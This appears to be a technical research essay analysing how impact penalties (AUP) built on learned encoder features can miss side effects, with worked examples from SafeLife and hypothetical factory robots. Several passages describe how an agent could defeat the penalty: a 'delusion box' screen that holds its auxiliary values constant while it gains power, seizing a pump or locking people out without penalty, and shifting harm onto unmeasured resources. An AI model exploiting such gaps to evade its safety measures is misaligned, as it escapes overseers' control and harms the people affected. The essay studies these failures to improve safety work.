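*Inverse dynamics* trains an encoder so that its features before and after a step can be used to predict which action the agent took. The features have to keep whatever the actions visibly change and can drop everything else.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, tested this in a world containing only coloured dots on a white background. The encoder could output 64 numbers, but when the agent controlled one dot, the features varied in essentially two directions, corresponding to the dot's horizontal and vertical position. There were four directions when the agent moved two dots independently, and two when the dots moved together. When the researchers added a dot that wandered by itself, the number of directions still matched what the agent controlled.

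This seems attractive for an impact penalty, which shouldn't penalize an agent for things that happen anyway. But the features only need to reveal the action, and the action may be obvious without its consequences. When the factory robot drives through the paint drum, its change of position shows that it drove forward, so the features can omit the drum. In SafeLife, the agent's movement and the four cells next to it are normally enough to identify the action, so the encoder could omit a green pattern three cells away, even if the action is about to make it collapse.

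Comparing frames several steps apart would help with delayed effects. Ivashkov and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, multi-step inverse models can recover the parts of the state relevant to control when the world has finitely many states. Their own model spans one step, and they note that the proofs don't cover their continuous setting. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses a contrastive version of inverse dynamics instead of predicting the action directly, but this also emphasizes the parts of the state that distinguish one action from another.

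### Features shaped by a reward

Another option is to take the features from a network that has learned a task. *Bisimulation* gives an exact rule for when two states are interchangeable for a given reward. In the definition used by Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, states s and t are equivalent if, for every action a and every group C of equivalent states,

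r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s into the group C. Suppose two states of the factory differ only in whether the paint drum is upright, and the drum neither affects deliveries nor gets in the robot's way. Every action then earns the same delivery reward in both states and leads to equivalent states. An encoder trained to merge equivalent states would give both the same features, so tipping the drum would carry no penalty.

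What an encoder keeps depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their final outputs, to find their way through a maze with six left-or-right choices. The network trained with DQN, which learns the value of each action, came to represent places similarly if the maze's symmetry made them equivalent. The network trained with PPO, which mainly learns which action to take, represented places similarly if they had the same best action. These groupings are very different, since only 5 percent of the pairs of places with the same best action were also symmetric.

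They trained a third algorithm, which learns values like DQN but gathers data like PPO, to find out whether the cause was the objective or the way each algorithm gathers data. It grouped the places as DQN did. In selected Atari games, features that reflected the environment's symmetries also transferred better to other tasks. A value-based agent might therefore be the better source of learned features for an AUP penalty, but even its features reflect what one task required.

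### Large pretrained encoders

Designers could also reuse an encoder already trained on a large collection of images or video. Such an encoder has probably learned to distinguish doors, vases and people, because they appear often, but it may be much worse at distinguishing patterns of SafeLife cells.

The evidence about these encoders comes from control tasks. Kosova and Croce summarize a 2026 comparison by Yeom and colleagues, who tested how well actions could be recovered from the features of pretrained models. Most of the benefit came from training on video, and predictive objectives added a modest advantage. In another 2026 comparison, Nilaksh and colleagues found that reconstruction-based models reproduced pixels more faithfully but were worse for planning. Both comparisons varied the models' pretraining and scale along with the objective, so neither shows that the objective alone caused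 the differences.

Pretrained encoders usually output hundreds of features or more, which would let readouts express many more goals. But in the SafeLife sweep, which went up to 64 features, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn as the number of features grew.

### Checking what an encoder has kept

An agent's success at a task is a poor guide to the information in its features. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied the dual goal representations of Park and colleagues, which describe a goal by how long it takes to reach from other states. They used simulated mazes, where they could calculate these distances exactly. In one test, they scrambled the distances to faraway goals, which lowered the correlation with the true order from 1.00 to −0.41. Success in a large maze fell by only 6.4 percentage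 points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither drop was statistically significant.

These agents evidently made little use of that part of the representation. An AUP penalty might depend on it heavily, because the penalty has to measure whether an action has made a distant goal harder to reach. Two encoders that give agents the same success rate could therefore produce very different penalties.

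Probes are a better test. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) set up a benchmark with 22 games that tests whether linear probes can recover the variables describing each game's state. A similar test would be easy in SafeLife because, with a single feature, it would be enough to measure how the encoder's output changes as green cells disappear and the rest of the screen stays the same. Turner and colleagues report no such measurement, so we don't know whether their encoder represented the green cells or reacted to something that tended to change with them.

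A probe can't replace a test of the whole method, though. *No Gaussian Required* makes this point about planning, where a probe can show that a feature is missing but not that a planner can use the features that are present. In AUP, a feature could contain the right information and the auxiliary agent could still fail to learn to control it.

### The frames the encoder learns from

Even with a perfect objective, an encoder can't learn about situations that its training frames don't contain. A SafeLife agent that chooses uniformly among nine actions performs any particular sequence of five with probability 1/9⁵, or 1 in 59,049. In the 12,500 frames collected from each level, we would expect that sequence about 0.2 times, and the agent would also have to start it in the right place. This calculation exaggerates the rarity of simple outcomes, because they can happen in many ways. But outcomes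 that require longer plans, such as filling most of a goal area and leaving through the exit, will almost never appear.

The random frames therefore show unskilled behaviour, while the penalty is supposed to measure what a capable agent could do. The encoder still gives an output for a screen that takes skill to reach, but only by extrapolating from much simpler screens. The auxiliary agent may make this worse, because it searches for a million steps for the screens with the highest output. The prior term in the CB-VAE's loss keeps outputs in a normal range only for the training frames. The highest outputs may well come from screens unlike the training frames, and then the attainable utility would largely measure the agent's ability to reach screens where the encoder's output is wrong. Nobody has checked whether this happened in SafeLife.

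Good reconstructions of random frames wouldn't rule it out. In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), an autoencoder trained on an agent's random actions learned to reconstruct the images properly, but the agent never solved its task and accumulated a reward of about −7,000.

Agents that explore better gather different frames, and *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. It trained a separate variational autoencoder on the observations of each of five agents. The autoencoders for two curiosity-driven agents, which reward themselves for finding things they can't yet predict, preserved layouts and object boundaries, while the one for a DQN agent produced blurry pictures. This is weak evidence, because it rests on judging the pictures by eye and because less varied frames are easier to reconstruct.

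Kosova and Croce addressed this by recording their walker at four stages of its training, so the clips ranged from early attempts to skilled walking. An AUP designer could do the same with an agent learning the task. But that agent would have no impact penalty yet, and outside a simulator it might cause the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent.

### How much detail to keep

Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on side effects at DeepMind, sees dangers in keeping too much detail and in keeping too little. If the features are very fine, most random goals over them will concern things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, and those goals will dominate the penalty. An agent that can't perceive individual molecules avoids this problem, because every arrangement of them looks the same to it. But if designers limit the agent to what humans perceive, its features may also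 miss a deadly gas, which people can't always detect.

Turner has objected that AUP measures changes in the agent's abilities, not in the world, so even arbitrary goals should register a large gain or loss of power. The SafeLife results only partly support him. Random weights on pixels, probably the closest thing in SafeLife to goals about molecules, gave substantial protection against side effects on only one of the four tasks.

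In her AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested making the representation as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to the human reward function. For example, if people prefer green vases to red ones, the features have to distinguish the colours, but they can leave out the exact positions of a vase's molecules if nobody cares about those. For AUP with weighted sums, the features would capture enough if some readout matched the human reward exactly. The error ε in the earlier bound would then be zero, and the penalty would count every change in the agent's ability to satisfy people if the auxiliary set included this readout.

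Designers don't have the human reward function, so Krakovna hoped to get suitable features from an agent that had learned by doing tasks for people. The higher layers of a household assistant's network, for example, might represent objects and their colours, and designers could define auxiliary goals as combinations of these features. She hadn't tried it. *Deconstructing deep active inference* gives some reason to think that the choice of layer would matter, since its autoencoder and a DQN agent had similar representations in their early layers but very different ones in the last two. Higher layers are more likely to contain what the tasks taught, but they may also have lost what the tasks never required. For example, an assistant that is never asked to check the air may not learn a feature for poisonous gas.

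Krakovna concluded that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and *value-agnostic*, meaning independent of what people want. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, and mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People might not mind losing ordinary water, but the loss could be serious if the water was special in some way, and the robot can't tell which case it is in from the physical event alone.

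She didn't think this made impact measures pointless. Human preferences could enter through the choice of features or the weights on different auxiliary goals. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might at least make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

The SafeLife encoder is a partial counterexample, since it reduced damage without any information about human preferences. But a SafeLife screen has no air molecules and very little other irrelevant detail. Wainwright and Eckersley had decided what the world contained and how to draw it, so they had already made many of the choices that Krakovna's rule would require elsewhere. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids the need for learned features by replacing the auxiliary Q-values with arbitrary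 scoring functions, such as ratings from smaller AI models.

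## Kinds of influence the features can miss

A *missed influence* is a change in what the agent can bring about that alters no auxiliary Q-value, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. This can happen because the agent's observations never show the effect, the encoder leaves it out, the readout weights cancel it, or the learned Q-function doesn't link it to the action that caused it. These problems need different remedies. For example, a better encoder can't help if the observations never show the effect. Often some penalty remains, but a penalty of a few hundredths of a point rarely changes what an agent does.

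### Effects the agent never observes

Turner and colleagues list distant effects among the problems they leave for future work. Turner has given the example of a robot that roams freely and has a big impact on something a mile away. He thinks that impact is unlikely to show up in any of the auxiliary values.

The auxiliary reward depends on the current observation, so a distant effect that changes nothing nearby matters only if the robot would later travel to where it can see the effect, and the reward is discounted over the travel time. At one metre per step, a mile takes about 1,609 steps, and with γ = 0.97 a reward that far away keeps about 5 × 10⁻²² of its weight. With the gridworld setting of γ = 0.996, it would keep about 0.16 percent. If a camera covered the whole mile, the robot wouldn't need to travel, but the effect might fill only a few pixels. SafeLife hardly tests these problems,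 because the agent's window covers nearly the whole level.

An agent could also prevent its influence from being observed. Turner has conceded that a very capable agent could defeat random auxiliary rewards with a "delusion box", a device that holds its auxiliary values constant while it gains power. Nobody has tested this with an encoder, but if the robot can put a screen in front of its own camera and display any picture, it can always obtain the picture with the highest encoder output, whatever has happened to the factory. Wrecking the factory then leaves its attainable utility unchanged. Setting up the screen might itself incur a penalty, but only a small one if the robot could also set it up a step later.

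### Small changes and changes that cancel

A reader of the SafeLife results suggested a different case to Turner, in which an autoencoder probably won't detect the death of one person in a world with a great many people. Turner replied that he didn't understand what the autoencoder was doing well enough to make a prediction, beyond saying that smaller changes in attainable utility are harder to detect.

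The signal could be very small. As a made-up example, suppose a single feature tracks the number of people in view, which typically varies by about 100, and training has scaled the feature to have a spread of about 1. One death then lowers the feature by 0.01. If the death also permanently lowers the best output the robot can sustain by 0.01, the penalty at the SafeLife settings is 0.1 × 0.97 × 0.01/0.03, or about 0.03. That is about a hundredth of the reward for filling one blue square. The encoder would also have to be very precise, because if its spread σ for a frame is 0.1, the death shifts the feature by only a tenth of σ.

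Adding a feature that registers the harm doesn't settle how heavily to penalize it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system has an incentive to choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing λ doesn't help much, since a high value shuts the plant down and a low one risks toxic waste. A latent feature has the same problem, because its scale reflects how much pictures vary, not how much people mind the differences. Designers could give some auxiliary rewards more weight than others, but they would need to know which ones to weight more.

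With several features, the readout can also lose information the encoder has kept. Suppose a robot diverts a river from one village to another, and the features include the water level in each. The highest level it can maintain falls by d in the first village and rises by d in the second, so the auxiliary reward it can maintain changes by (w₂ − w₁)d, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two levels. If the weights were equal, the penalty would miss the diversion completely. Weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are almost never exactly equal, but they differ by less than 0.1 about 19 percent of the time. On average they differ by 1/3, so the expected penalty is a third of what it would be if both villages had lost d.

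Adding readouts quickly makes cancellation unlikely. The chance that four independent readouts all nearly cancel is about 0.1 percent. The main SafeLife experiments used only one feature, so cancellation could not occur. In AUP_proj, the version with random pixel weights, it could occur whenever a pattern moved to a part of the screen with similar pixel weights.

### Slow effects

At γ = 0.97, a change 100 steps away keeps about 5 percent of its weight. Suppose the robot cracks a pipe, and 100 steps later the floor gives way. From then on, the highest encoder output the robot can sustain is 0.2 instead of 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for this delayed loss is only 0.046, compared with 0.97 if the loss were immediate.

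An error of 3 percent in either of the Q-values being compared could hide this effect. The auxiliary agent would also have to crack pipes often enough during its own training for the network to learn the consequences. If the agent never cracked one, the network could estimate them only from any similar situations in its training data. With γ at 0.996, the effect would keep 67 percent of its weight.

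A simulator can also catch slow effects by running the futures after acting and after doing nothing forward before comparing them. This method led one gridworld agent to leave the off switch alone. Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent does nothing after its first action, so if it jumps, it can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. That seems better, but the penalty for an action would then change whenever training changed the policy.

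Longer simulations also magnify trivial differences. In a chaotic world, walking around may eventually change the weather, and a penalty on every such change would discourage the agent from moving at all. As Lindner and colleagues point out, changing the weather usually doesn't matter, but it would matter a lot if the agent caused a hurricane. The penalty has to distinguish harmful changes from trivial ones, and simulating further ahead isn't enough to achieve that.

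### Other people's options

Even with perfect observations, features and Q-values, the penalty could miss large effects on what people can do, because every Q-value describes the agent's own abilities. Suppose the factory robot changes the lock on the storeroom and keeps the only key. The workers can no longer get in, but the robot can still enter at any time, so its attainable utility for being in the storeroom doesn't change and neither does the penalty.

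Krakovna gives a much more serious example against a version of AUP that uses the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. If an AI system's job were to design new viruses, this version would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at the job. It would not penalize the system for accidentally letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, as long as the pandemic didn't make the system any better at designing viruses.

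The general difficulty, according to Rohin Shah, is that designers want people to stay able to pursue their own goals, but the penalty limits changes in the AI's ability to pursue its goals. Shah thought that keeping the AI's power low would probably protect people's ability to pursue their goals. But he doubted that penalizing changes in the AI's ability to pursue its own reward would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing. The storeroom lock suggests that low power isn't always enough, since an AI needs little power to lock people out of a room.

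*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes impact as changing which values control which resources. To verify that an optimization procedure helps all goals equally, Hubinger replaces AUP's average with a standard deviation and drops the absolute value. Suppose one action raises the attainable utility of ten goals by 1 each, and another raises one goal by 10 and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average change is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The standard deviation would therefore reveal favouritism that the AUP penalty averages away. But if it used only the robot's own Q-values, it would also be zero for the lock.

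Other methods measure someone else's situation directly. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes one method that makes an agent take another agent's value into account, and another that rewards an agent for a human's *empowerment*, roughly how much control that person's actions give them over what happens next. These methods could detect the lock, but the agent needs some model of the other person, which the SafeLife version of AUP deliberately avoids. In their gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues also criticize empowerment for depending on how the actions are encoded.

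### Do most goals share the same means?

The best reply to most of these worries is that an encoder doesn't have to represent everything that matters. If different goals depend on the same means, losing one ability makes many other goals harder to achieve, and the penalty responds even if no feature represents the original loss. Turner and colleagues start by observing that reading their paper takes time away from learning woodworking, and that someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. They then ask whether the optimal values of many reward functions are correlated in the same way.

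In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of a wide range of reward functions, and that such a general decrease often lowers the value of any particular one. They also think this might explain why Schaul and colleagues (2015) could train one network to predict values for many goals at once.

Five random goals were enough in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues argue that if values weren't correlated, they would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before drawing one that resembled "don't have side effects". But a random reward can detect a side effect without resembling that goal. Suppose a mistake permanently cuts off half the states the agent could otherwise reach, and the agent can stay in any state it reaches. With γ close to 1, most of a reward's value comes from its best reachable state, which has a 1 in 2 chance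 of being in the lost half. There is then only a 1 in 32 chance that all five goals miss the mistake. If the mistake cut off just a tenth of the states, all five would miss it 59 percent of the time.

This explains the gridworld result fairly well, but it relies on every reward covering every state. A reward over learned features can be unaffected by some differences between states. The gridworld experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a penalty can detect the loss of something its features leave out.

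The SafeLife evidence is mixed. One auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects, which fits the hypothesis. But the task's own reward failed as an auxiliary reward, so the correlation doesn't hold for every reward. A simpler explanation for the encoder's success is that its output could respond directly to the green cells, whether or not most goals share the same means. Painting over the green cells before the pictures reach the encoder could separate the two explanations. If the penalty still protected the cells, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

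A reviewer of the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues found the argument unconvincing because it combined variation from the choice of auxiliary reward with variation from the choice of action. This objection is important because values can be strongly correlated over most actions and still differ on the one that matters. Suppose that 99 of 100 actions change a counted goal and an uncounted goal by the same amount, typically about 1, with some changes up and others down. The last action lowers the uncounted goal by 10 and leaves the counted goal unchanged. The correlation over all 100 actions is still about 0.71, but the penalty for the last action is zero. If that action also helps with the task, the agent will tend to learn it during training.

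Some features may give the agent auxiliary goals that its actions make no easier or harder to achieve. A comment on *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* contrasts the number of paperclips, which optimization can change, with the number of perpetual motion machines, which it can't. In AUP, a goal of the second kind adds nothing to the sum of changes but still counts toward the number of goals the program divides by. If nine out of ten auxiliary goals are like this, the penalty is a tenth of what it would be without them.

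### Two small worlds

Whether the reply works depends on how the parts of the world connect. Suppose a robot's camera shows only a workshop, and the robot's only feature is the share of the workshop's machines that are running. A town's water pump is a mile away, and the robot can take over the pump's controls during one step only.

In the first world, the workshop and the pump share a power line, and the pump takes half the power, so the robot can keep only half the machines running. If it controlled the pump, it could switch the pump off and run them all, raising its best feature value from 0.5 to 1. At γ = 0.97, this changes the auxiliary Q-value by 0.97 × 0.5/0.03 = 16.2, which gives a penalty of 1.62 at λ = 0.1. Gaining control of the pump is penalized even though the camera never shows it, because the power line is a bottleneck.

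In the second world, the pump has its own supply. Taking over the pump doesn't help the robot run any more machines, so the penalty is zero. Raising λ or γ won't change this, and neither will adding more auxiliary rewards about the workshop. But the town loses its water supply to the robot in both worlds. If we measure the change with a reward of 1 for every step the pump is off, the robot's attainable utility rises from 0 to 32.3 in each.

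Time doesn't act as a bottleneck for the penalty, even though a step spent on the pump isn't spent on the workshop. The penalty compares taking over the pump with doing nothing, which also uses up a step, so the lost time cancels. Likewise, in the woodworking example, an agent that reads loses no more woodworking time in that step than one that does nothing, even though both would have done better to start sawing.

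The penalty in the first world also depends on the robot having only one step in which it can take over the pump. If it could equally well do so a step later, it would lose only one step of extra output by waiting, and the penalty would fall from 1.62 to about 0.05. The penalty for a permanent loss doesn't shrink in this way. If the robot cut the shared power line, the best feature value would drop permanently from 0.5 to 0, and the penalty would be 1.62 even if the robot could also have cut the line later.

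Most real environments probably lie between these two worlds. Electricity and money are useful for so many purposes that large changes in the agent's access to them should affect almost any set of features, at least if the auxiliary agent has learned to use them. A robot's features are much less likely to respond to its control over one particular pump.

### When leaving something out is costly

Missing an influence does no harm by itself. In the world with separate power supplies, the robot has no reason to take over the pump if its job is to run the workshop. If its job were to water a field next to the pump, it would have one, and the penalty for doing so would still be zero.

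In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when an objective leaves out some of the things people value. In their model, the world has L attributes, such as diversity or well-being. People want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

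In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes only the first two, overall utility rises at first and then falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair. Under a further mathematical condition, the damage can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

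That last condition matters, as Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, x and y. Overall value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below 0. Maximizing x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is worse than starting at x = y = 3, where the total is 6, but slightly better than starting at x = y = 2, where it is 4. If y could fall to −10, the agent would push it all the way down to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7.

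Neth therefore proposes a different condition for when optimizing a proxy does harm. Some omitted feature must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present one. This seems realistic for many things people rely on. However, the results describe only where optimization ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to AUP, because the theorem's proxy depends only on the state of the world, while the AUP penalty also depends on the action. But similar reasoning applies. If using up a resource helps with the task and otherwise affects neither the task reward nor any auxiliary Q-value, the agent does better by using it up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as justifying impact avoidance, and one of their remedies requires the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant.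 Neth objects that this is hard to do with attributes nobody can measure. The same objection applies to a penalty on learned features, which can hold constant only what affects those features.

The penalty can even shift harm from a resource the features measure to one they miss. Suppose an agent can do its job in two ways. One earns 3 points but permanently damages something the features measure, which incurs a penalty of 0.97. The other earns 2.5 points and destroys something the features miss. The agent would choose the first without the penalty, but the penalty reduces its value to 2.03, so the agent chooses the second.

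Omission is therefore most dangerous when a resource is useful for the task, hardly useful for the auxiliary goals, and important to people. This combination is less common than it might seem, because a resource that helps with one job often helps with others. But adding more readouts of the same encoder won't remove the danger. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used at once can all leave out the same thing.

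### A test with planted influence

A reviewer asked Turner and colleagues whether the size of the penalty could measure how well an agent avoids side effects. One could test this by introducing an influence of known size into a small environment and measuring the penalty. The workshop and the pump would be suitable for this test. With a few thousand states, a computer can calculate the exact attainable utility of any reward, including rewards that weren't used to build the penalty.

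The experimenter would train an encoder and an auxiliary Q-function as in SafeLife, then vary how much of the pump's power can reach the workshop. The robot's gain in control over the pump, measured by the reward for keeping it off, stays at 32.3 throughout. With exact Q-values and a feature that tracks the running machines, the penalty should be 1.62 when all the power can reach the workshop, 0.81 when half can, 0.16 when a tenth can, and zero when none can. Held-out rewards should also include random rewards over the whole state, so the test doesn't depend on one choice of goal.

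To find where the signal disappears, the experimenter could calculate the penalty in stages:

| Auxiliary rewards and Q-values | If the signal first disappears here |
|---|---|
| Random rewards over the full state, exact Q-values | The planted influence is too weak or the comparison with waiting hides it |
| Random rewards over what the camera shows, exact Q-values | The observations don't show it |
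| Many weightings of the encoder's features, exact Q-values | The encoder leaves it out |
| The readouts actually drawn, exact Q-values | The weights cancel it |
| The same readouts, learned Q-values | The Q-function doesn't link it to the action |

The rewards have different scales, so each result should be divided by the penalty for a reference action, such as permanently breaking one machine. A dummy control that isn't connected to anything would show how much of the penalty comes from error in the Q-values. Another useful test would offer the agent an increasing bonus for taking over the pump. If the penalty works as calculated, the agent should take over the pump only when the bonus reaches about 1.62 in the world with the shared line, and for almost any bonus in the other world.

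No one seems to have published such a test for an AUP penalty with learned features. The gridworld levels come close, since each contains a known side effect and a hidden deduction for causing it. But Turner and colleagues used them to check whether agents caused the side effect, not to compare the size of the penalty with the size of the loss. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli later measured how much agents could still earn on 1,000 random rewards, but their experiments didn't use an encoder.

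Others have suggested related tests. Lindner and colleagues recommend stress-testing impact penalties with extreme inputs, as designers of financial trading systems do. Krakovna has proposed an environment in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should make the agent choose the first option at some value of λ, whereas under a bad one the agent would switch straight from taking over the world to doing nothing as λ increased.

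## What happens when the representation changes

A SafeLife run lasts a few hours, and its encoder stays fixed once the autoencoder is trained. A factory robot might work for years. In that time its designers could install machines that appeared in no training frame, retrain the encoder on newer pictures, or replace the robot's model of the factory with a better one. Any of these changes can alter the penalty for an action, even if the action has the same effects as before.

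In 2018, Turner listed requirements for impact measures, including that they should be ontology-invariant. An *ontology* is the set of categories in which a system represents the world. Under this requirement, an agent that represents its perceptions differently but acts in the same way, with the same effects, should calculate roughly the same impact. In July 2020, Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures by this list, and pointed readers to a later series of posts. He therefore no longer holds AUP to this standard, but ontology-invariance still matters in practice because a change in representation may change the penalties after designers have tuned λ to them.

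### New objects and a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder always gives the same output for the same picture, so penalties in familiar situations don't drift. But it also gives an output for pictures of things that weren't in its training frames, and nothing marks that output as unreliable.

Suppose a SafeLife level contains a new kind of fragile cell. If it looks the same in greyscale as a familiar red cell, the penalty for losing either is the same. If the new cell hardly affects the output, destroying it incurs almost no penalty. The cell might also push the output far outside the usual range. For example, if it raised the highest output the agent can sustain from 0.5 to 3, the penalty for permanently removing it would be 0.1 × 0.97 × 2.5/0.03, or about 8.1, which is more than the reward for filling two blue squares.

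Training does little to determine which of these happens. In an extreme case, part of the screen is black in every training frame. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights for a black pixel multiply zero, so minimizing the reconstruction error doesn't adjust them. The network's response to anything that later appears there depends partly on the weights' random initial values.

Turner and colleagues also froze the auxiliary Q-function, which can make errors about a new object even if the encoder represents it perfectly. Suppose cells of the new kind grow back after ten steps. A Q-function trained when all such losses were permanent may give a penalty of 0.97, although the exact value is 0.25. A penalty that is too low is more dangerous. If a new machine gives the robot much more control over the feature, but the auxiliary agent never trained with one, the robot could take over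 the machine without changing its estimated attainable utility. Retraining only the Q-function should correct both errors without changing the auxiliary goal.

The append-spawn task introduced spawners partway through training, but Turner and colleagues had already included them when training the autoencoder and the auxiliary network. Their runs with unlimited levels used new arrangements of the same kinds of object. The 2020 study therefore didn't test what happens when a new kind of object appears.

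The most closely related later experiments don't test it either. Miret and colleagues trained safety agents on one SafeLife task, froze them and used them to guide new agents on other tasks. On the tasks with still patterns, the frozen safety agents worked about as well as ones trained from scratch, which suggests that what an agent learns about avoiding damage can carry over between SafeLife tasks. An AUP encoder might not transfer as well, because it learns only from pictures, without the side effect signal those agents had. The 2022 gridworld experiments by Turner and colleagues used no encoder.

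A direct test would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could train the encoder and the auxiliary network on append-still-easy alone, train the task agent on append-spawn, and compare its side effects with those under the original procedure. A third run with the old encoder and a retrained auxiliary network would show which of the two frozen parts caused any difference.

### The same information in different coordinates

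Retraining can also change the features without changing the information in them. In the CB-VAE, the order of the features is as arbitrary as their signs, because the prior term sums a separate loss for each feature and the decoder can adapt to any order. Two training runs can therefore produce the same features in a different order, or with some signs flipped, and have the same loss.

A rotation mixes the features, much as turning the axes of a map mixes north and east. This encoder's loss favours some orientations over others. Although the standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, the encoder gives each feature its own independent spread, and a rotated version would generally need correlated spreads, which the encoder can't represent. Other encoders may have no preferred orientation. For example, if a contrastive method compares frames by the dot product of their features,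 rotating all the features together doesn't change any comparison.

Now suppose a factory robot's encoder has two features, which measure how full a paint tank and a battery are, and the robot can keep both full at once. The readout weights are 0.9 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. Puncturing the paint tank removes 10 units from the highest total the robot can attain in the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is

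0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The designers then retrain the encoder, and the two features change places. If the weights stay in their old positions, the penalty for the same puncture is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

At λ = 0.1, the retraining has lowered the penalty from 0.9 to 0.1, even though nothing in the factory has changed. If a shortcut through the tank earns an extra 0.5 points, the robot does better to avoid it before the retraining and take it afterwards.

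A change of sign can do more harm. If the paint feature now rises as the tank empties, a positive weight rewards an empty tank. The robot can get an empty tank whether or not it punctures the tank, so the penalty for the puncture would be close to zero.

Retraining can also change a feature's scale. Suppose a new feature is the cube of the old one, so each can be calculated exactly from the other. A permanent fall in the highest sustainable output from 0.5 to 0.2 becomes a fall from 0.125 to 0.008. At the SafeLife settings, the penalty for this fall drops from 0.97 to 0.38.

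The division in the original AUP penalty cancelled simple changes of scale. Overman and Bayati leave it out of their own method, because they adjust λ during use:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the last outcome was on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. In AUP, a similar rule could raise λ to compensate for an encoder that halved every penalty. But λ would rise only after people had observed enough harm, and no increase in λ can restore a penalty that has fallen to zero.

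### Random draws that survive retraining

Designers could draw new weights after each retraining, so that nothing depends on the old order of the features. Whether the average penalty then stays the same depends on how they draw them. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this, but the answer follows from the definitions. Suppose the new features are φ′ = Tφ, where the matrix T reorders, reverses or rotates the old ones. Readout weights w then give the reward

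w·Tφ = (Tᵀw)·φ

Using w with the new features is therefore equivalent to using Tᵀw with the old ones. If Tᵀw has the same distribution as w and the Q-values are exact, the expected penalty for every action stays the same.

Turner and colleagues drew each weight independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Reordering the features doesn't change this distribution, but flipping a feature's sign does, because the equivalent weight on the old feature would lie between −1 and 0. Weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 keep the same distribution under both changes, but not under rotation. With two features, the possible weights fill a square, and rotation moves its corners. *Direction-neutral* weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so their distribution stays the same under all three changes. Drawing each weight independently from a standard normal distribution produces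 such weights, as does choosing a random direction and giving the list of weights a fixed length.

To compare the three, suppose an action lowers the first feature's total by 10 whatever the robot does afterwards. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is:

| Weights | Original features | Features swapped | Rotated by 45° | Rotated, one sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
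| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Random direction, length 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

When the weights are between 0 and 1, flipping the sign of one feature can change an event's average penalty from 7.1 to 2.4.

These figures are averages over many draws. A single readout with weights between 0 and 1 could give any penalty from 0 to 10 for the original features, so one redraw can change the penalty as much as the swap did. With 30 readouts, the penalty would typically be within about 0.5 of its average of 5. When there is only one feature, a direction-neutral draw of length 1 gives it a weight of 1 or -1 with equal probability. Including both signs in the auxiliary set removes this randomness.

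None of these draws survives stretching, because doubling a feature doubles its contribution to the reward.

### Categories the old model lacked

Sometimes the new model divides the world differently, and no reordering or rotation turns the old features into the new ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which the agent calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent's designers replace its classical model of physics with a quantum one, the new model may not refer to atoms, and the goal would then have no clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

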